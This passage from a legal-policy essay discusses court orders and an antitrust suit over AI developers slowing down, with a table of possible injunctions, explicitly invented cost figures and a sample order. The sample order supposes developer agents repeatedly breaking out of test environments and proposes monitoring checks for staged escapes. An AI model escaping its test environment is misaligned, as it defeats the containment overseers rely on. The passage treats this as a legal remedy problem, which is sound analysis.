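OpenAI can argue that its pause in training makes an order unnecessary. The plaintiffs will reply that OpenAI could resume at any time and that its pause does not bind the other four companies.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that slow down together face a different legal problem under antitrust law. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to coordinate a slowdown (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

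The companies might argue that the risk of catastrophe justified any agreement they made. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. That reasoning depends little on how serious the danger is.

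The defendants would do better to deny that they agreed to anything. Several AI executives have publicly supported a slower pace, but separate statements are not necessarily an agreement, and antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. The defendants might also defend a common safety standard, rather than a common limit on the pace of development, by arguing that it makes their products better.

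This antitrust suit indirectly strengthens the case for a public decision. A company that fears its rivals' recklessness may be unable to make a deal with them, but it can obey a statute or court order without one. The San Francisco defendants should be careful about settling on identical limits, because doing so could look like the kind of agreement the antitrust plaintiffs allege.

### Five possible orders

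If a judge finds that the law allows a court order, there may be several possible orders to choose from. These differ in how much they restrict and how easily the judge can correct a mistake.

| Order | What it restricts | If it proves to be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of tests and incidents | Secrecy only; the models keep running | Nobody can take back a published secret, so dangerous details should go only to the court and its experts |
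| Outside testing | Each new model, until testers report | The developer has lost some money and a few weeks or months |
| Staged release | New models, which only vetted users may use at first | The developer can widen access within days |
| Time-limited pause | Training, or a practice such as AI-run research, until a fixed date | Work resumes, but rivals may have moved ahead |
| Full halt | All more capable systems, indefinitely | Staff, investors and customers may have left for developers outside the order |

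Refusing an order can also have irreversible consequences. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall every copy. A short order against publication is therefore easier to justify than one against a model that runs only on the developer's computers, where the developer can switch it off.

The best order depends on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and each order stays in force for a year. The costs and effects of the orders in the table below are invented. Each figure in the last five columns is the order's cost plus the remaining expected loss, in billions of dollars, and the lowest in each column is in bold.

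| Order | Cost | Risk removed | 0.1% risk | 0.4% risk | 2% risk | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 10 | 40 | 200 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Disclosure | 0.1 | 2% | **9.9** | 39.3 | 196 | 490 | 1,960 |
| Outside testing | 2 | 10% | 11 | **38** | 182 | 452 | 1,802 |
| Staged release | 10 | 25% | 17.5 | 40 | **160** | 385 | 1,510 |
| Time-limited pause | 50 | 40% | 56 | 74 | 170 | **350** | 1,250 |
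| Full halt | 400 | 70% | 403 | 412 | 460 | 550 | **1,000** |

When the risk is 2%, a level at which the *Winter* test works very badly, staged release is the best order and a full halt is worse than doing nothing. A full halt becomes the best order only when the risk is above about 12%. If the halt shifted so much work to developers not covered by the order that it removed 45% of the risk instead of 70%, it would be the best order only when the risk was above 70%.

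The table also shows the cost of misjudging the probability. Ordering a halt when the risk is really 0.1% is about $393 billion worse than ordering disclosure, while ordering only disclosure when the risk is really 20% is $960 billion worse than ordering a halt. If the judge considers 0.1% and 20% equally plausible, the average is about 10%, and the pause is best. The pause also allows evidence to arrive before it ends, provided the order requires someone to collect it.

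A court cannot simply pick the lowest number, however. An injunction has to address the violation that the claimant proved, or will probably prove, and should go no further than necessary. Suppose that a claimant shows that a developer's agents repeatedly broke out of their test environments, and offers respectable but disputed evidence that AI-run research would make later models harder to control. A sensible order might provide that:

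- within seven days, the developer disconnects its test environments from the internet, and a neutral expert checks that it has done so;
- for 90 days, no AI system starts or directs an experiment to build a more capable model unless a named employee has reviewed the plan and recorded the reasons for approving it;
- by day 60, the expert tests whether the company's monitoring detects staged escapes, and reports to the judge and both sides;
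- the 90-day restriction lapses unless the claimant proves at a new hearing that the evidence justifies extending it, and ends early if the developer passes tests that the judge specified at the start.
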